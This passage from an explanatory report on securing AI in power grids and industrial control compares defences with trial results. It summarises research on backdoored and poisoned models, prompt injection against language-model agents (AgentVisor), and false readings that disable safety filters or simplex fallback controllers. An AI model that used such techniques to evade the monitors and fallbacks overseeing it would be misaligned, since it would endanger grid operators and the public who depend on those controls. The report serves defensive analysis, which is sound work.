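DHS revised the template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. DHS promised further guidance by the end of March 2025. President Trump revoked the original executive order in January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. According to GAO's follow-up, the recommendation was still open in February 2026, more than a year after GAO reported the gaps. DHS expected to complete the work by 31 March 2027 and attributed the delay to a wider federal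 review of infrastructure policy.

### How long a site could run by hand

If a utility stops trusting its software, it may have to operate equipment manually. The SANS Institute, which sells cyber security training and certification, asked 696 industrial security professionals how long their sites could do this. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 40 per cent did not know, and that 15 per cent, or about a quarter of those who did know, said more than 48 hours.

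Other SANS surveys are more reassuring. SANS found that 61 per cent of water facilities had tested manual operation without their usual control screens and confirmed that it worked, and that 56 per cent of organisations in 2023 had a documented and rehearsed plan for running in a reduced or manual mode. These results can all be true, because switching to manual control is easier than sustaining it.

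Staffing may explain much of the difference. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. A utility with ten unstaffed sites could staff them for two days with 20 people on 12-hour shifts, but would need 42 people to do so indefinitely. Many utilities automated their sites specifically to avoid employing those people.

Managers may not realise how limited the manual option is. Hinton reports that in a separate survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue after an attack. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) contrasts this confidence with engineers' doubts. The comparison is rough because the surveys had different respondents. Still, an executive who has never watched a manual drill could easily overestimate how long manual operation can last.

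*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the US industry group OT Cyber Coalition, cites the 15 per cent figure. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and argues that the United States should make the ability to keep operating a central aim of its AI security policy. But the figure describes a site that has lost its normal control system, which is much worse than losing one AI model. An operator who distrusts an AI solar forecast can go back to conventional weather predictions without sending anyone to a substation. The 48-hour question applies to AI when a model controls equipment directly, or when an attack disables the conventional automation that would have replaced the model.

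### Why surveys do not give an attack rate

In the same SANS survey, 34 per cent of respondents confirmed an incident in their industrial control systems during the previous year. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reported 22 per cent, based on 330 respondents. Attacks may well have become more common, but the number of respondents also more than doubled, and a change in who answers can raise or lower the figure even if the danger stays the same.

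Claroty (2026), which sells protection for industrial equipment, surveyed 2,000 business and technology leaders, and 58 per cent said a cyberattack had affected their operations in the past year. SANS asked about incidents, which need not affect operations, so Claroty's figure should be the lower of the two, but it is much higher. The difference probably comes from the wording and the choice of respondents, and neither survey drew a random sample of all industrial sites.

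Both surveys also count affected organisations rather than attacks. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance of an incident in a year, independently of the others. A company with 50 sites then has about a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of reporting at least one, compared with 1 per cent for a company with a single site. A survey that reaches more large companies will therefore find a higher share of companies with incidents, even if no site is at greater risk.

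Such surveys provide even less information about attacks on machine-learning models. The incident categories in Christopher's 2025 survey ranged from ransomware to insider mistakes, but none covered a manipulated model. About a fifth of his respondents worked in energy, so the results are not specific to power grids.

Researchers have occasionally asked about machine learning directly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. A more recent Cisco survey of over 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries found that 40 per cent considered cyber security a top barrier to adopting AI, according to OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI*. These answers measure preparedness and worry, and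 an organisation without tools to detect a poisoned model could not say whether it had one.

### Basic security or protection for models

Security specialists disagree about what utilities should do first. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, wants companies to see what is happening on their industrial networks before they add AI. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026), he argues that many companies already cannot tell whether an attack, a malfunction or a mistake caused a stoppage, and that autonomous software will make this harder. The smaller Polish heat plant had this difficulty with ordinary PLCs. Lee also asks whether a company could keep operating if its AI supplier disappeared overnight.

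Lee reports that organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across industry. Organisations with such monitoring probably also have more security staff and better backups, so the monitoring may account for only part of the gap. Only 13 per cent of Christopher's respondents said they could see every stage of an attack, from the first break-in to its effect on equipment.

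Recent incidents support the case for basic security. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the devices in the American water attacks should not have been on the internet and some had default passwords or no password.

Research on machine-learning security reaches a similar conclusion. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) argues that academic threat models often differ from what attackers do. Many published attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, rely on computing gradients. Drawing on three real-world case studies, the paper argues that actual attackers use simpler tactics and that researchers should consider an attack's cost. It covers machine learning in general, so it does not establish how someone would attack a grid model. Attackers may also adopt more complex methods once simple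 ones stop working.

Others argue that utilities must build defences into a learned system before they deploy it, because it will be hard to replace later. John Strand, who owns a security company, complains in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) that official advice ignores how difficult old industrial equipment is to fix. Some systems have run for decades, and owners cannot replace them, or even isolate them from the network, without disrupting essential services. Strand's complaint concerns conventional technology, but a utility could create the same problem by installing thousands of devices that contain poorly protected models. Stewart and colleagues recommend cyber-informed engineering, in which designers consider security from the start.

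How hard a machine-learning model is to replace depends on where it is installed. Justin and Paternain's load-shedding controller was quick to retrain, but a model inside a meter or relay may stay there as long as the hardware does. A utility may also have scrapped its older system and lost the staff who could run it. It would then find it hard to operate without the model, even if the model is easy to retrain.

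If a small utility can fund only one project, and its machine-learning forecast only advises operators, changing a default password on its remote-access gateway will almost certainly prevent more harm than testing the forecast against subtle attacks. The case for putting basic security first is weaker when software controls the grid autonomously. If that software split the grid, monitoring could help investigators explain why, but it might not stop the software in time. The utility would therefore need both basic security and protection for the model before switching the software on.

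CSIS favours faster adoption with safeguards because waiting also costs money. It estimates that congested transmission lines in the United States cost more than $20 billion a year and expects AI to reduce that cost by adjusting each line's limit to the weather. If every utility had to complete its basic security work before using such a tool, customers could wait years for the savings.

Many participants in this debate have products or methods to promote. Dragos sells network monitoring and an AI product. Dragos and Claroty were among the seven vendors that sponsored the 2026 SANS survey. Lee teaches courses for SANS, and Christopher, who wrote the survey reports, used to work for Dragos. Companies that sell industrial security products, including Claroty, founded the OT Cyber Coalition. Even Idaho National Laboratory promotes cyber-informed engineering, the method its researchers recommend.

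Because of these connections, Lee's article, the SANS survey and the coalition's report are not independent sources, though that does not make the advice wrong. CERT Polska, a public body with no monitoring product to sell, found default passwords and exposed gateways when it investigated the Polish attacks. That finding is better evidence for putting basic security first than any of the surveys.

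## Which defences hold up when tested, and what operators are told to do

Operators cannot prove that most learned models are free of backdoors or will resist every altered input, so the safest defences are those that still work when the model is wrong. Other defences try to keep false data away from the model or make it harder to fool. Trials are most informative when the attacker knows how the defence works and can adapt to it, but many trials don't include such an attacker.

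### Fixed limits and protective relays

The simplest defence is to limit what a model can do, such as the cap on how much load Justin and Paternain's controller can disconnect at each site. The limit applies whether the attacker poisoned the training data, altered an input or planted a backdoor. An attacker who knows the limit can still push the output up to it, so engineers have to make sure the grid can survive output at that level.

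A protective relay takes its own measurements and can disconnect equipment whatever the AI model does. It does not help if the attacker can also access the relay, as intruders did at two sites in Poland.

Both defences depend on engineers choosing the right limit. Rafy's simulated safety check, for example, became unreliable when it overestimated how much power the lines could carry. A stricter limit would allow for such mistakes but would also block useful actions on ordinary days. Engineers can block fewer useful actions by letting the model act freely in safe conditions and removing its control just before conditions become unsafe.

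### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, has three parts: a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that switches between them.

 

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that takes over from the pilot and performs a predefined roll and pull-up to avoid hitting the ground. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the simple controller does not have to perform as well as the complex one, so engineers can choose a simple one they can verify.

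Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small network with its own solar panels, diesel generator and battery. A neural network with about 199,000 parameters kept the solar equipment's output near 480 volts. The safety limits were 3 per cent above and below 480 volts, so the upper limit was 494.4 volts. The backup was a conventional droop controller, which adjusts voltage in proportion to an imbalance in power.

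To decide when to switch, Damare and colleagues calculated a barrier certificate, a function h of the microgrid's state that is positive only where the droop controller can still keep the voltage safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module predicts h one step ahead, assuming that the network's proposed action goes through. The droop controller takes over if

ĥ − λ ≤ 0

where ĥ is the predicted value and λ is the largest possible error in the prediction. Suppose h is now 0.05, the proposed action would lower it by 0.04, and the prediction could be wrong by 0.02. The worst case is −0.01, so the module switches. It also switches if the state might leave the range for which λ is valid.

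In one test, the researchers replaced the network with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the droop controller took over at 492.1 volts on average, 2.3 volts below the limit. Without that takeover, the voltage would have crossed the limit about 2.8 steps (9 milliseconds) later.

Switching so late preserves the network's speed advantage. The network brought the voltage to within 1 volt of the target in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 to 116 for the droop controller. The module never intervened in ordinary runs, so it did not reduce performance there.

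Damare and colleagues then searched for states in which the network would fail, starting from 100,000 states in each of three configurations. They found 19 in total. The network alone broke the voltage limit in all 19, and the takeover prevented every violation. The proof covers any action the network might output, so it should also hold for a network with a backdoor or poisoned training data. But it assumes that the equations describe the microgrid accurately and that the decision module receives the microgrid's true state.

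### False readings at the safety controller

An attacker who knows about the decision module can falsify its readings. If every voltage reading were 5 volts too low, a module that switched at a reported 492.1 volts would act at a true 497.1, after the voltage had crossed the limit. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) describes a general attack of this kind on controllers that block unsafe actions. The attacker uses false measurements to shift the estimated state towards the middle of the safe region, and does not need a model of the equipment.

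Researchers have designed controllers to withstand such attacks, and *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) reports testing one in simulation and on a real drone. Malware needs a different precaution because it could alter the safety controller itself. *S3A* (2012) puts the safety controller and decision module on separate hardware and monitors the main computer for signs of intrusion.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to driving by pairing a learned driving model with a safety layer that uses fixed geometric rules to find obstacles in lidar data. The researchers made the learned model miss a stationary obstacle in its lane. The simulated car hit the obstacle in every run without the safety layer and in none with it, but with the layer it stopped and did not finish the route. Each run ended when the car came to a full stop, so the test could not show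 whether it would have found a way round.

The safety layer's main drawback is excessive braking. When the missed obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, an earlier version braked and the car stalled. A version that used the learned model's lane markings eased off the accelerator instead, and the car completed the route.

Using the model's output in this way can undermine the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues prove that the layer must not rely on a component that also feeds the obstacle detector it is checking, because one fault could then mislead both. Their trial assumes that all sensors work correctly, even though the safety layer and the detector read the same lidar. It therefore does not cover the laser attacks by Sato and colleagues, which caused a vehicle with a rule-based obstacle detector to crash.

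### One-way links

A one-way link lets data leave the OT network but carries nothing back. In the strictest version, a data diode, the sending side has only a transmitter and the receiving side only a receiver. An intruder who takes over an AI service on the business network then cannot use the link to reach the equipment.

CISA's joint guidance of December 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, recommends one-way data transfers but reports no trial of them. The physical principle is simple, so a trial would mostly reveal installation mistakes, such as a forgotten maintenance connection.

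The one-way link protects against intrusion, including attempts to manipulate a model or controller from outside. It does not check whether data is true, so false readings pass through as easily as genuine ones. A corrupted forecast can also still affect operations if an operator acts on it. The main drawback is that the model cannot send commands back.

### Second sensors and moving targets

Checking a reading against a second source can work well if the attacker cannot reach both. In Xia's simulation, a fixed check that also read household meters stopped nearly all unsafe requests. Checks against physical laws alone are easier for an attacker to learn, as Islam and colleagues showed with generated false data.

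An operator can also change the grid to expose false data. Equipment on some lines can alter how much power flows for a given difference in voltage angle, which changes the table H that an attacker needs. In the earlier toy grid, the attacker hid an overload by lowering the readings on lines A–R and A–B by 3 each. If the operator halves the power that A–R carries for a given angle difference, the same attack leaves a residual of 1.22, above the alarm threshold of 1. If the operator reduces that power by 20 per cent instead, the residual is 0.40 and the attack still passes.

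The change therefore has to be large compared with ordinary meter errors, and it may push power away from the cheapest routes. An attacker can also work out the new H from fresh measurements, so the operator has to change the settings again before the attacker has collected enough of them.

In *ROAM*, Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026) shuffled the sensors' labels instead. Every few seconds, a device that collects grid measurements reassigns the labels, and the control room uses a secret key to reverse the change. An attacker who aims at one sensor is then likely to hit another, where the false value conflicts with readings from neighbouring sensors. The table shows the share of attacks on a 14-node grid that reached their target unnoticed.

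| Sensors shuffled | Key secret | Key stolen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 31% |
| 20 per cent | 13% | 46% |
| 40 per cent | 5% | 29% |
| All | 0.9% | 5.5% |

When the attacker had stolen the key and little shuffling was used, the defence was worse than having none, because faulty unshuffling put some false values back where the attacker wanted them. A learned model can restore the labels without a key, but it took about 91 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 for the method that uses a key. Combining the two methods took 18 milliseconds.

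Haider and colleagues also trained an attacker that could see how many sensors the defender was shuffling. On each of three grids, fewer than 3 per cent of its attacks went undetected. However, the error in the control room's estimates at the targeted sensors rose from 15 to 38 per cent on the 14-node grid, so an attacker could distort the operators' estimates even when detected.

In a hardware test with 19 measuring units, 18 of them virtual, the defence neutralised 85 per cent of the attacked data frames. This result probably overstates how well the defence works. Even without shuffling, the ordinary check caught 69 per cent of the altered sensors, so these attacks were weaker than the undetectable ones that Liu and colleagues proved possible. The test also excluded attackers fast enough to work out the new labels before the next frame of data.

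### Records of where data and models came from

Provenance records show who produced a data set or model and who has changed it since. They address data poisoning, backdoors and other model manipulation. CISA advises operators to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and to find out where the product's models run. Operators should also control who can change their data and seek contracts that let them switch AI features off.

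The guidance does not report how many manipulated models such records have caught. A cryptographic signature can reveal a change made after the supplier signed the model, but a dishonest supplier would sign the backdoored version. The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues means that no efficient inspection could distinguish some backdoored models from clean ones. After an incident, an operator can still use the records to find out which other sites received the same model.

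A large utility can refuse to buy from a supplier that will not answer its questions, but a small one may have little choice.

### Hardened training and learned detectors

Developers can train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Damare and colleagues retrained their network while the droop controller was running the system. When the droop controller kept control for long enough, the retrained network handled all 19 states that had previously made it fail. With the shortest period tested, some of those states still caused violations.

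Retraining added little delay, finishing less than a millisecond after the network was due to resume control. But the researchers tested the retrained network on the same 19 states and did not search for new ones, though an attacker would. Retraining on live data also gives an attacker a chance to poison that data.

A learned model can also be the defence. The load-shedding model by Tackett and colleagues advises which customers to disconnect when an attacker makes the grid unstable. A conventional calculation first raises the alarm by fitting recent measurements to a set of waves of the form

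A·e^(σt)·cos(ωt + φ)

If σ is positive, the wave is growing. At σ = 0.1 per second, for example, it doubles in about seven seconds. The learned model then predicts which cuts would restore stability.

Most of the AI's recommendations were right, but it missed about a third of the cuts that would have worked. Operators can make it more cautious, but it will then miss more of them. Tackett and colleagues discarded simulations that stopped too early to judge, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. They also assumed that the defender still controlled most of the breakers. The trial shows that AI can help defend the grid against an attack, but it does not show whether the AI itself could withstand one.

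### Filters against prompt injection

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) protects a language-model agent with a separate supervisor that never receives raw external text. Before the agent uses a tool, the supervisor checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's request and whether details such as the recipient are correct. If a check fails, the supervisor returns the reason and the agent tries once more.

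With the defence in place, attacks succeeded 0.65 per cent of the time across the tests, and the agents' success at their proper tasks fell by 1.45 per cent on average. The defence helped most when the attacker was the user. Seven kinds of attack that succeeded 83 to 97 per cent of the time without a defence never succeeded against this one.

An outage-planning tool is more likely to face instructions hidden in documents. Without a defence, six of the seven attacks of this type succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time, so they were a weak test of any defence. The seventh succeeded 45 per cent of the time.

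Ying and colleagues used handwritten attacks on office-type tasks such as banking and travel, but left out attacks that a computer optimises against its target. An attacker who knew the design might exploit the agent's second attempt, which goes ahead without another check. The supervisor examines only tool use, so it would not stop a planted comment from distorting the agent's advice.

### Human approval and manual control

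Human approval can stop any attack that produces a visibly wrong recommendation. CISA recommends it for important actions and advises training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor. CISA does not report any test of how often reviewers catch manipulated outputs.

Human approval takes time, which the AI was often meant to save. California's analysts needed about 40 hours to review about 700 outage requests, or 3.4 minutes each. If they spent one minute on each AI recommendation, the work would take about 12 hours, but they would have less than a third as long to notice a mistake. An attacker who knows that people review the output can also keep false forecasts within the range of ordinary errors.

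Approval is too slow for controllers like the microgrid's. Manual operation can be a fallback for slower processes, although operators at many sites do not know how long they could sustain it.

### How the joint guidance compares with the trials

The guidance covers most of these defences, and CISA and its partners say that following it is voluntary. They also advise operators to consider, before adopting AI, whether an established tool would be enough.

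| Defence | What the agencies advise | Evidence from trials | Could the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a simple controller | Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | Prevented all 19 violations in a simulated microgrid | Not tested there; false readings can defeat similar designs |
| One-way links | Push data out of the OT network | None reported | Not tested |
| Checks on inputs | Use alternative sensors and look for anomalies | Label shuffling left under 3 per cent of attacks unnoticed | Yes, within limits |
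| Provenance | Ask for component lists and control access to data | None reported | Some backdoors escape inspection in theory |
| Hardened training | Refine models and update threat models | Fixed known failures in a microgrid controller | Not tested |
| Prompt-injection filters | Treat prompt injection as a risk specific to AI | Attack success of 0.65 per cent in office tasks | Not tested with optimised attacks |
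| Human approval | Involve people in important decisions | None reported | Not tested |

The advice to keep a non-AI fallback has the best support, because it rests on mathematical proof as well as experiments. The guidance gives no method for calculating when to switch to the fallback, which was the hard part of the microgrid design.

The agencies say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT because the models are unreliable and can, for example, invent plausible facts, so this advice would apply even without an attacker. Xia's more recent results are encouraging, with no violations in 174 unsafe cases involving false solar data, but they are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7 per cent. Industrial safety standards require some protective functions to fail less than once in 1,000 demands, and demonstrating that would take about 3,000 relevant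 cases without a failure. The agents in Xia's tests also made mistakes when someone planted a note or the records were wrong.

### Rules with legal force

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A machine-learning controller that sheds load to prevent a blackout would probably qualify, but a solar forecasting tool used only to advise staff probably would not. The Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cyber security.

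Developers of high-risk systems must provide for human oversight and take appropriate measures against data poisoning, altered inputs and other attacks. For infrastructure components, they assess their own compliance without an outside examiner.

These duties have not started. An amendment in 2026 moved the date for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, according to 송 (2026, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*), who also cites an estimated compliance cost of €29,300 per system a year. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) likewise projects that the law will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*) considers the law too demanding and argues that the amendment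 mainly bought time.

The Act lists remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, as high-risk, but it excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A selfie check for a bank account is therefore exempt from the high-risk duties on biometrics, even though fraudsters routinely attack such checks.

NIS2, the EU's network-security law, applies to many energy, transport and digital infrastructure organisations whether or not they use AI. They must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

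The Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are mandatory for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. They cover access, software changes, suppliers and recovery plans, but mostly leave out local distribution networks. Their central category is equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that only forecasts a day ahead could fall outside this category, even though a false forecast can leave too few generators running the next day.

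UN Regulation No. 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life and show regulators how they do so. It applies to new cars in the EU and several other markets, and its list of threats includes spoofed satellite navigation messages. The United States has not adopted it, and general federal advice on vehicle cyber security is voluntary. A separate US rule restricts connected-car software with links to China or Russia, but it does not address how well the software resists attack.

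None of these rules prescribes a test in which an attacker who knows the defences tries to mislead a learned model while an examiner records what the equipment does, and none sets a maximum success rate for such attacks. An operator could comply with the rules that apply to it without knowing how large a false reading would defeat its fallback.
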